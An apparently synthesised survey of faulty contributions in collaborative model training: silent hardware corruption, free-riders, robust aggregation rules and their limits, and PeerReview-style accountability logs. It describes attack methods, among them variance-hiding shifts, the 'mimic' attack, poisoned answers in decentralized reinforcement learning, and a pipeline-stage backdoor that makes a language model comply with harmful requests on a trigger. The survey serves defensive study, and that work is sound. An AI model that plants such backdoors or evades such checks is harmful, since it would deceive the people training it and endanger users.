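# Detecting and attributing faulty contributions in collaborative model training

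## Shared training and the ways a contribution can be faulty

In collaborative model training, several parties jointly train one machine-learning model, each contributing computing power, data or both. Some groups train this way because their data are private and cannot be shared, others because no member could afford the hardware alone. Each participant, or peer, computes a change to the model, called an update, and sends it to the others. The finished model contains everybody's updates. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, point out that any single peer can jeopardize the whole run by sending incorrect updates, "deliberately or by mistake".

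The usual defence is robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of outliers but does not identify who sent them. Accountability protocols from distributed systems research, such as PeerReview, require every machine to keep a record that others can audit, so that a fault leaves evidence against the machine responsible. How much these protocols help in training depends on what peers send, who receives it, and how it can be wrong.

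### One training step

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, which are a long list of numbers. In each step, a computer runs a batch, a small sample of the training data, through the model and calculates the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. The computer then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Moving all the parameters slightly against the gradient usually lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

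With n peers, each computes a gradient on its own batch. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, write the shared step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

where θₜ stands for the parameters at step t, γ for the size of the move, gᵢ for the update from peer i, and F for the rule that combines the updates. In ordinary training F is the average, and an average offers no protection at all. Suppose one peer knows what the others will send and wants the result to be some vector v. It sends n·v minus the sum of the other updates, and the average is then exactly v. Ninety-nine honest peers out of a hundred make no difference.

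### Who sends what to whom

In data parallelism, each peer holds the whole model and works on different data. In the simplest version, a parameter server collects all the gradients and returns the new model, but the server's traffic grows with the number of peers. Most large systems instead use all-reduce, where the peers average the gradients among themselves. In the "butterfly" variant that Gorbunov and colleagues build on, every peer cuts its gradient into n slices and sends slice 1 to peer 1, slice 2 to peer 2 and so on. Each peer then averages the slices it receives and sends the result back to everyone. The traffic per peer stays close to the size of the model, and nobody sees another peer's complete gradient. Each peer can introduce a fault either when it computes its own gradient or when it averages its slice of everyone else's.

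Large models may not fit on a single peer, so pipeline parallelism gives each peer a few consecutive layers. Each peer passes its intermediate results (activations) forward to the next, and gradients of those activations travel back. The next peer computes directly on a wrong activation, with no averaging to dilute it. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error can grow from layer to layer and cross a detection threshold only several stages later, so that the detector flags an honest peer.

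In federated learning, each peer (usually called a "client") keeps its data local. A server sends out the current model, each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the change in weights, and the server combines these changes. Others cannot repeat a client's training because they are not allowed to see its data.

In a fourth arrangement, each peer keeps its own copy of the model, mixes in what its neighbours send, and takes a gradient step on its own data. There is no server or global average, and no participant sees the whole network. A faulty peer can even send different versions of its model to different neighbours, a fault called equivocation.

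In decentralized reinforcement learning, unlike the settings above, peers exchange text. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies this for GRPO, a common method for improving a language model's reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a fixed rule scores each answer for its format and whether its final result is correct. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a high advantage more likely. Peers can divide up the writing of answers and exchange them all, after which each peer scores the answers and updates its own copy of the model. A malicious peer affects the others' gradients indirectly, through the answers it supplies.

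### Bad chips and buggy code

Some faults are caused by hardware, without anyone intending them. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines silent data corruption as occurring when a hardware fault produces an incorrect result without any error signal. The software then continues with the incorrect result. Meta (2025) notes that in synchronous training, the machines then exchange corrupted gradients as if they were correct.

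The best recent measurement comes from ByteDance. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector inside the company's own training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had shown up as training failures. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. Older figures are of the same order of magnitude. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini, and six interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run on roughly 16,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 count works out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and it includes only corruption bad enough to stop the job.

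Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a system that immediately repeated any training step with suspicious metrics, about 0.25% of all steps. Hardware corruption showed up in 6% of those repeats, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. This matters for designing an accusation procedure because the other 94% of alarms had another explanation.

These are rates for professionally run data centres. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that even there, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Only a quarter of the corruption cases they tracked were detected before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year into service. A volunteer's ageing graphics card has probably never had such a test, so the rate in an open collaboration may well be higher.

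Ma and colleagues trained identical models on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones. On the worst machine, at its worst step, the error was about 5% of the size of the true gradient. The loss during pre-training hardly differed, but the weights drifted to a different solution. When the same machines fine-tuned a model, some runs had loss spikes that could ruin it. Xia and colleagues deliberately flipped bits in two small language models and found that the effects of the faults that raised the loss most tended to fade. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how the model relates words to each other, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end, so monitoring the loss is a poor way to catch lasting errors.

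These faults are hard to attribute mainly because they are intermittent. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew to be defective, and one run diverged. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, the share of exact repeats that reproduced the error ranged from 100% down to a millionth of a percent. An honest peer with such a chip can send a wrong update, then get the correct answer when challenged to repeat the work. A cheat who does the work correctly only when challenged would leave the same evidence.

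Software bugs can also be hard to tell from hardware faults. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers lost days or weeks hunting for software bugs when the cause was bad chips. Lei and colleagues describe an apparent hardware fault that was caused by the training framework writing outside its allotted memory. A bug that behaves the same way on every run is even harder to find by comparing peers' results, because peers that all use the same release will agree on the wrong result.

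### Free-riders and attackers

A free-rider wants the finished model, or the payment for helping, without doing the work. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists the standard tricks: return the model unchanged, return it with a little noise, or submit the difference between the last two global models as one's own update. Two peers who use this last trick send identical updates, which are easy to spot, so *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) also considers a version with added noise, as well as peers who train honestly at first and stop later. Without a server, a free-rider mixes in its neighbours' models but leaves out its own gradient.

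Training mostly converges despite free-riders, but whoever pays them loses money. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) tested this with 30 peers training a small digit classifier. Its privacy-preserving scheme paid a fixed share to every update above a set quality threshold. Late in training, updates made of pure noise regularly cleared the threshold and earned as much as honest ones. Open runs have to filter updates constantly. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates at each step, and an average of 16.9 had theirs included.

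Self-interested peers can also exaggerate their contributions. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) deals with peers who amplify their gradients to pull the shared model towards what suits them, without meaning to break it.

Saboteurs, unlike free-riders, want to damage the shared model. Dolatabadi and colleagues test cases where a participant sends constants, random values, results with flipped signs or stale results in place of real ones. Free-riders also send several of these, so evidence about an update will seldom show whether its sender was lazy or hostile.

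A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, and an attacker who plants one wants everything else to go well. In the set-up of *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker controls some of the clients and uses their gradients to steer the shared model towards a prepared "Trojaned" one, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays up. Blagoev and colleagues showed how little it can take to spread unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning. One peer in four submitted correct solutions to school mathematics problems that opened with the words "All hail to the thief". After about 40 rounds the honest peers' models put the phrase into nearly all their answers. The cause lies in the advantage, a single number that rewards every word of a correct answer alike. (There was no trigger here,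 so this is a cousin of the backdoor and not a strict case.)

### Wrong work and harmful input

An auditor can check whether a peer followed the protocol without knowing its motives. If the peer sent noise, a stale update or an update corrupted by a flipped bit, repeating the computation from the same inputs on sound hardware gives a different result. If the peer ran the prescribed code on poisoned data, the repeated computation matches bit for bit, so recomputation cannot detect that the update is harmful.

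Boudou and colleagues distinguish Byzantine peers, which may send anything, from peers with poisoned data, which follow the algorithm on local data that the attacker fixed before the run. They prove that Byzantine peers can do more harm to stability, which is how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. Stability limits the gap between performance on training data and on unseen data. With f faulty peers out of n, a convex loss and a near-optimal robust aggregation rule, poisoned data worsen stability by a term that grows like f/(n − f). Byzantine peers can worsen it by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third of the total. As f approaches half of n, the poisoning term approaches 1 and the Byzantine term grows without limit. The formulas do not carry over directly to neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but they are still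 a good reason to think that forcing peers to compute honestly would reduce the harm an attacker could do, even one who keeps full control of the data.

Whether a contribution breaks the protocol depends on how much the protocol prescribes. If the data are public and the protocol assigns each peer its batch, using other data is a violation, and repeating the computation will reveal it. In federated learning, peers supply their own data and can hide almost anything in them. Blagoev and colleagues' poisoned answers may or may not break the rules. A handwritten answer does if every peer must sample from the same shared model, but if peers may bring their own models, it is hard to name a text that would.

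### From tolerating a fault to proving it

Tolerating a fault means that training still progresses as intended, possibly without anyone noticing the fault. Detection establishes that a fault occurred, attribution connects it to a particular peer, and proof convinces people who were not there. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 stops at attribution. It compares checksums from each device and removes the faulty device within minutes. One operator controls the whole cluster, so nobody else needs to be convinced. Among strangers, an accusation alone is weak evidence because the accuser may be the faulty peer. Accountability therefore requires evidence that others can check and, equally, a way for a correct peer to clear itself.

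Hash functions and digital signatures make such evidence possible. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A peer that publishes the hash of its update therefore commits to that update before revealing it. A digital signature ties a message to its sender, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it and anyone can check it. Two contradictory messages signed by the same peer prove equivocation. A valid signature on a single update proves who sent it, but not that the update is correct.

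### The dials of a threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker, and results obtained under different assumptions are hard to compare. The most familiar assumption is the share of faulty peers. Most work keeps it below one half because, as Boudou and colleagues note, no general guarantee is possible beyond that point. The share also depends on which peers are counted. Dolatabadi and colleagues apply the limit to each pipeline stage separately, so a stage with three replicas can have at most one faulty peer, however many honest peers work in other stages.

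Faulty peers may also collude. Gorbunov and colleagues let them coordinate freely, while Dolatabadi and colleagues first assume no coordination and later relax this assumption. *XFED* (2026) argues that large-scale collusion is unrealistic, especially among a few organisations, because a successful attack typically needs about a fifth of the clients, but it also presents an attack that needs no coordination. Coordination is also easy in a Sybil attack, where a single party joins under many identities. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) says this can be as simple as registering several fake clients. Where a party can easily create identities, an assumption about the share of faulty peers is of little use.

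Attackers also differ in what they know. Gorbunov and colleagues assume attackers who know everything except the honest peers' secret keys and the internals of a shared random-number generator. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) points out that many attacks assume access to honest peers' data or gradients, which is already a privacy breach. This is a fair criticism of the attacks, but a defence that holds against an all-knowing attacker is stronger for it.

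The last difference between settings is whom the participants trust. In much work on federated learning, they trust the server. Dolatabadi and colleagues place trusted verifiers between the pipeline stages, and assume honest peers at the first and last layers and throughout a warm-up period. Gorbunov and colleagues trust no particular peer. This choice largely determines how much an accountability protocol has to do. A verifier that everyone trusts and that sees every message can exclude a peer without having to prove the fault to the others, but peers without such a verifier need evidence that each of them can check.

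## Where robust aggregation fails

Checking an update and excluding its sender take time, and training continues meanwhile. Robust aggregation works within the training step, replacing the average F with a rule that a few bad updates cannot move far. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proves that another weighted average would not work, because with any fixed non-zero weights, a single peer who knows the other updates can still choose the result.

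### Four rules and one bad number

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter k it returns

F(g₁, …, gₙ)ₖ = median(g₁ₖ, …, gₙₖ)

The trimmed mean also goes parameter by parameter. It sorts the n values, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest:

F(g₁, …, gₙ)ₖ = (sum of the n − 2b middle values) / (n − 2b)

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. It gives each update a score,

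s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and f the assumed number of faulty peers. Krum then returns the one update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. A variant called MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Both need the distance between every pair of updates, so the work grows with the square of the number of peers.

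Centered clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous step, and limits how hard any update can pull on it:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖)

Updates within a distance τ of v count in full. The rule scales down any other update's difference from v to length τ, so no peer can move the result by more than τ/n.

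Suppose a model has a single parameter and five peers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100. The mean is −19.2, which would move the model a long way in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0. Trimming one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.97. Krum with f = 1 scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest score. The two peers at 1.0 score 0.01 and the outlier scores about 20,000, so the result is 1.0. Centered clipping with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5 returns 0.9, and would return the same value if the fifth peer had sent minus one billion.

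### What the rules guarantee

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put the guarantees of these rules into one form. A rule F is robust with coefficient κ if, for every group S of n − f peers,

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖², summed over the peers i in S

where ḡ is the average update of the group. Whichever n − f peers turn out to be the honest ones, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of their own updates. If the honest peers all agree, the rule must return exactly what they sent. If they disagree, attackers have some room, and most of the attacks on these rules exploit it.

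No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose ten peers, one of them faulty, send nine zeros and a single 1. If the sender of the 1 is faulty, the honest updates are identical and the rule has to return 0. If that peer is honest and one of the others is faulty, the rule receives the same values and still returns 0. The honest average is then 1/9 and the honest variance is 8/81, so the squared error is 1/81, or one eighth of the variance, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 10 and f = 1.

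The known rules are some way above this floor. Ignoring constant factors, Allouah and colleagues found that the coefficient of the trimmed mean shrinks towards zero as the number of faulty peers does, while those of Krum and the median stay around 1 because both rules discard most of what honest peers send even when nobody is faulty. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, tightened the figures for Krum and gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, years after practitioners had come to prefer it. For 25 peers with 5 faulty, where the floor is 0.33, their formulas put the best possible κ between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for a MultiKrum that averages 20 updates.

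The coefficient also limits how well training can end. Allouah and colleagues proved that if each honest peer computes its gradient on all of its data, T steps lead to a model at which the squared length of the honest peers' average gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L · (ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ*) / T

Here G² bounds how much the honest gradients differ from each other, L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ* is the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Longer training removes the second term but leaves the first.

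These methods all assume that fewer than half the peers are faulty, and the older proofs assume much more. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the median and the trimmed mean under the assumption that every honest peer draws its data from the same source. For the median, it also assumes that the gradients have bounded variance and skewness. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for centered clipping covers at most one faulty peer in ten, and its error bound includes a constant of 4,000 that they did not try to improve.

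Krum's original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n and honest updates whose noise, which comes from computing each gradient on a small random batch, is low compared with the true gradient. With 25 peers (n), 5 of them faulty (f), Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical noise in an honest update to be less than an eleventh of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training nears its goal while the noise does not, so the condition eventually fails.

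### Shifts that stay inside the honest spread

Discarding outliers only works if harmful updates look unusual, and *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that they need not. In its attack, colluding peers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, then all send the same slightly shifted value, μ + zσ, with z around 1. On any given parameter, many honest peers are further from the mean than that. If all peers draw data from the same source, the attackers can estimate μ and σ from their own data, without seeing the honest peers' updates.

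The median moves because the colluders all submit the same value. With 24 colluders among 50 peers, the median equals that value if two honest values lie beyond it, and two usually do for shifts of up to 1.75σ. Krum does even worse. In a model with d parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2dσ², because both contain noise. If the colluders shift each parameter by zσ, the squared distance between an honest update and their common update averages (1 + z²)dσ². For any z below 1, the colluders are therefore closer on average to the honest peers than the honest peers are to each other. The colluders' updates are also identical, which lowers their Krum scores further.

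Baruch and colleagues tested an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in which a fifth of 51 peers shifted every parameter by 1σ. Krum lost 66% of the accuracy that the model reached without an attack. Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select candidates and then trims them, lost 52%, and the trimmed mean lost 45%. Plain averaging lost the least, 28%, because a 1σ shift by a fifth of the peers moves the average by only 0.2σ. It is still not a usable defense, because a single peer can defeat it completely with a cruder attack.

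In a single step, an aggregation rule cannot reject faulty contributions that are indistinguishable from honest ones. However, the shift that attackers can hide is proportional to σ, so reducing σ limits it. Larger batches reduce σ but require more computation. Averaging over time also reduces σ, with far less added computation.

### Steps in the wrong direction

An aggregate can be close to the true gradient and still point in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Three honest peers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two faulty peers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is one of the honest values and only 0.2 from the honest mean, but its sign is wrong, so the step raises the loss.

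With more parameters, the inner product of the aggregate and the true gradient takes the place of the sign. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding components, and it is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. A small enough step lowers the loss only if the inner product is positive. Xie and colleagues proved that when just under half the peers are faulty, those peers can make it negative under the median once every component of the gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 12 faulty peers among 25, that threshold is 0.29σ, and the gradient components in a converging run will eventually fall below it.

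Xie and colleagues tested the median and Krum on CIFAR-10, with 11 faulty peers out of 25 in the Krum test. After 100 passes through the data, the faulty peers began sending reversed gradients, large ones against the median and small ones against Krum, and both rules failed. Krum's theorem guarantees an update in the right direction, but with 11 faulty peers out of 25 it requires noise about 59 times smaller than the gradient. Xie and colleagues do not claim that the earlier theorems were wrong, but their own proof against Krum allows honest updates to differ from their mean by as much as the mean's own length, which is probably closer to practice.

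Xie and colleagues responded with a new definition that counts a rule as tolerant only if the expected inner product is never negative. This is a better test, but it doesn't provide a rule that passes. Reducing noise again helps in practice, since a wrong sign can occur only when there are honest values on both sides of zero.

### Pushes that add up

Both attacks do little damage in any one step, but they repeat the same small push for thousands of steps. A rule that uses only the current step's updates cannot detect the repetition. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a version of this limit for permutation-invariant algorithms, whose result would not change if the updates were reshuffled among the peers at every step. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this property. For any such algorithm and any share δ of faulty peers, given enough peers, they construct a training problem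 on which the final loss remains above the optimum by at least the order of δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so the error grows without limit as the minimum gets flatter.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient, each peer sends a running average,

mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

which covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. An honest peer's noise differs from step to step and largely cancels out, but a push that always goes the same way does not. With β = 0.99, about a hundred steps, the honest spread falls to a tenth of σ or less. A steady push of 0.5σ, invisible before, is now at least five standard deviations from the honest mean. Attackers can still shrink their push to fit the narrower spread, but then it does correspondingly less harm. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum together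 with a suitable robust rule brings the error down to zero over time when all peers draw from the same data. In their CIFAR-10 tests with 25 peers, momentum improved nearly every rule against nearly every attack, and centered clipping with momentum came close to training without attackers.

The proof assumes that the same peers are faulty throughout. If a different set of peers can be faulty at each step, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. A party that can return under a new identity therefore escapes the defence, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. Momentum thus needs a lasting link between an identity and what it sent, which is part of what accountability needs, but it does not determine which peers are faulty. Karimireddy and colleagues call the permanent removal of suspected workers, which a rival method uses,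 "a decision of high risk".

### Honest outliers

Aggregation rules that choose a central value can fail even when no peer is faulty. Suppose an odd number of honest peers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. Skewed distributions cause a similar error. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, where adding more peers does not close the gap. They warn that such long-tailed gradients are typical of language tasks, while in standard image recognition with large batches the noise is close to a bell curve and the median may do well enough.

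Nearly all the published attacks and defences described so far were tested on handwritten digits and small photographs, so the results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a large language model would lose if its trainers replaced the average with a median. In one exception, Gorbunov and colleagues pre-trained ALBERT-large, a language model from 2019, with almost half the peers malicious. They combined centered clipping with audits.

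The problem gets worse when peers hold different data. A hospital that treats a rare disease will send unusual updates throughout training, and these may be the most valuable ones. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. In one test, 20 honest peers held different digits, some much rarer than others. In another, the digits were balanced, but 5 of the 25 peers were faulty and only copied one honest peer's updates. This "mimic" attack over-represents the copied peer, and because the copies are real gradients, they don't look suspicious.

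| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The figures are accuracies on test images. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Without an attacker, the model trained with the median learned only the two or three most common digits. Under the mimic attack, every robust rule did worse than the plain average. Centered clipping performed well in both tests, probably because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them.

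Bucketing, the remedy in the table, randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group and passes the averages to the aggregation rule. The averages resemble each other more than the original updates because their variance is s times smaller. However, one faulty peer contaminates its whole group's average. If 5 of 25 peers are faulty, groups of two produce 13 averages, up to 5 of them contaminated. Groups of three produce only 9 averages, so 5 contaminated averages would be a majority.

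Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the random groupings, and in their experiments bucketing did not withstand the strongest attacks. Their alternative, nearest neighbour mixing, is deterministic. It replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, before applying the rule. In the five-peer example, each honest value becomes 1.0 and the −100 becomes about −24, so the median is 1.0. They proved that this reduces the coefficient κ of Krum and the medians to the order of f/n, the best possible. Both methods make it harder to use a rule's rejections as evidence, because an outlying input to the rule no longer corresponds to a single peer.

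Neither remedy gets below the floor. In the example of the nine zeros and the 1, the server could not tell a faulty peer from an honest one with unusual data. A peer with unusual data is an outlier at every step, so momentum can't average the difference out as it does with batch noise. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training algorithm there are cases in which the final squared gradient is at least of the order of δζ², where δ is the share of faulty peers and ζ² is the variance between the honest peers' true gradients. More computation does not lower this bound.

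There are two ways around it. Gorbunov and colleagues limit their protocol to public data from which every peer can sample, so ζ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues point to models with enough parameters to fit all the honest peers' data at once. At such a solution every honest gradient is zero, so the honest peers agree more as training proceeds, and the error can vanish. However, the theorem requires the variance between honest gradients to stay below B² times the squared average gradient, with B² smaller than 1/(60cδ). If c is the 4,000 proved for centered clipping and one peer in ten is faulty, B² must be below 1/24,000. The true requirement may be far milder, since nobody optimised these constants. But a language model that reads most of its training text only once does not come close to fitting all of it, so the argument is weaker there than for a small classifier.

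### Backdoors within the bound

A robustness coefficient limits how far the aggregate can be from the honest average, but not what the model learns to do with an input that no honest peer has tried. An attacker can look for an update that creates a backdoor and still lies within the spread of honest updates, as Baruch and colleagues did in 2019. In their experiment, 12 of 51 peers trained the model to give a fixed answer whenever a picture had a bright square in one corner, while keeping each parameter within a fifth of a standard deviation of the honest mean.

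On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of triggered pictures under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point, from 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% of triggered pictures under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum. Ordinary accuracy there dropped from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, a noticeable loss, but a server training a new model has no attack-free figure to compare with. Plain averaging again weakened the attack, to 7% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on digits, but more aggressive settings raised the digits figure to 100%.

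Momentum and mixing leave less room for such updates but still allow some. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem, and their guarantees cover only overall accuracy.

### A faulty majority

If three of the five peers in the one-number example send −100, the median is −100, and so is Krum's choice. No other rule could avoid this failure. When two groups are the same size, either could be the honest one, and if their updates are far enough apart, any result will be far from those of at least one group. The floor f/(n − 2f) rises steeply as the number of faulty peers approaches half. Among 100 peers, it is 0.5 with 25 faulty, 2 with 40, and 24.5 with 49.

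Several methods fail well before half the peers are faulty. Bulyan tolerates at most (n − 3)/4 faulty peers out of n, and bucketing multiplies the share of faulty inputs that the next rule must tolerate. If a Sybil attack gives one party the majority, a robust rule will treat the honest peers as outliers and discard their work. Aggregation cannot prevent this, because its only standard of correctness is what most peers send.

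### Pipelines with nothing to average

Every rule so far needs several estimates of the same quantity, but a pipeline stage produces only one set of activations for each batch. Several peers may hold copies of the same stage, and a robust rule can combine their weight gradients. Their activations, however, differ even when no peer is faulty, because each copy processes a different batch. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the methods developed for data parallelism do not apply to pipeline parallelism.

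*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a single stage of a model can plant a backdoor in it. The researchers split Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, into four stages of four layers each and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage, and so never saw the prompts or answers as text. The attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever they contained a trigger word. With the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. The validation loss, the usual measure of progress on held-out data, was almost the same as in a run without an attack. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of the harmful prompts.

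The starting level was 80% because fine-tuning left the model giving unsafe answers to about 20% of the prompts even without an attacker. The attack accounts for the other 74 percentage points. The experiment covers one small model and one subject, and the attacker had to know the base model and which layers belonged to the stage. Both are easy to learn in an open collaboration, where peers need the weights to work on them. Each stage had a single holder, so there was no second version of the attacker's layers to average or compare with the first.

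### Limiting damage before anyone is identified

Even so, robust aggregation can keep a bad contribution from harming the model before anyone knows who sent it, which no accountability protocol can do. In the one-number example, an auditor might later prove that the fifth peer should have sent 1.0 instead of −100. With plain averaging, the model would by then have moved 19.2 times the step size in the wrong direction, and the honest peers would have computed every later gradient from the wrong place. Expelling that peer would not undo the damage, so the group would have to return to an earlier copy of the model and lose the work done since. The median gives a sound step immediately, even when the bad number comes from an honest peer with an intermittent chip fault.

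Robust aggregation also makes auditing easier. Gorbunov and colleagues use centered clipping to limit the damage an attacker can do in one step, and random audits to catch those who keep trying. Serious damage then takes many steps, each of which could expose the attacker, whereas without clipping an attacker who could ruin the model in one step would need to escape detection only once.

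## Accountability protocols: logs, witnesses and verdicts

To expose an attacker, an auditor needs a reliable record of what the attacker did and a way to convince the other peers. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a protocol that provides both for almost any system of computers that exchange messages. Every peer keeps a log of its messages, and a few other peers, its witnesses, replay the log with the standard software. Any difference between the replay and the log is proof of a fault. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) credits PeerReview as the first general method for adding accountability to an existing protocol. Haeberlen and colleagues tested it on file servers, email and video streaming, not on machine learning, but the design does not depend on what the messages contain.

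### A fault that no single peer can see

Haeberlen and colleagues use a toy protocol for sharing a resource such as storage to explain the problem. Each peer has 10 units to lend. A client requests some number of units, and the server grants the request if it has enough left. Otherwise it holds the request until another client releases some.

Suppose B has 10 units to allocate, and A asks for 8 while C asks for 5. A correct B grants one request and makes the other wait. If B answers A's request with a grant of 5, A can tell on its own that B is faulty. But if B grants 8 units to A and 5 to C at the same time, it has allocated more than it has, and neither client can tell, because each received a proper answer to its own request. Someone has to compare the two answers to detect the fault.

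This is equivocation, because B's two answers imply different things about how much it had left. Neighbours in decentralized training face the same problem when a peer sends them different versions of its model.

### The log and its hash chain

A PeerReview log is a list to which a peer can only add. Entry k consists of a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as "send" or "receive") and a content cₖ. With each entry the peer computes a hash,

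hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ || sₖ || tₖ || H(cₖ))

where H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash covers the previous one, so hₖ depends on every entry up to k. If a peer alters entry 15, then h₁₅ changes, and so do h₁₆, h₁₇ and all later hashes.

The chain alone would not stop a peer from rewriting its log and recomputing all the hashes, so peers regularly give each other authenticators. An authenticator is a peer's signature on a sequence number and its hash, σ(sₖ, hₖ). Whoever holds one can request the entries up to sₖ, recompute the hashes and compare the result with the signed value. If they differ, the signature proves that the peer tampered with its log. An authenticator took up 156 bytes in the 2007 implementation, and it would be no larger for a log entry containing a gradient of many gigabytes, because the content enters the chain only as a hash.

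### Signed receipts for every message

A peer could still leave inconvenient messages out of its log, or invent some it never received. To prevent this, both sides commit to each message as they exchange it. When A sends a message to B, four things happen:

1. A adds a "send" entry with the message and B's name to its log, and computes the new hash.
2. A sends B the message together with the previous hash, the sequence number and A's signature on the new hash.
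3. B recomputes the new hash from what it received and discards the message if the signature does not fit. Otherwise B adds a "receive" entry to its own log and returns an acknowledgement, which contains the same three items for B's log.
4. A checks the acknowledgement in the same way. If no valid one arrives, A turns to B's witnesses.

Each side now holds the other's signature on a log that includes the message. A "receive" entry must contain the sender's authenticator, so B cannot claim to have received a message that A never sent.

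### Exposing a forked log

The faulty server in the toy protocol, B, has one remaining way to hide its fault. It could keep two logs, one with only A's messages and one with only C's. Each log on its own would be consistent with correct behavior.

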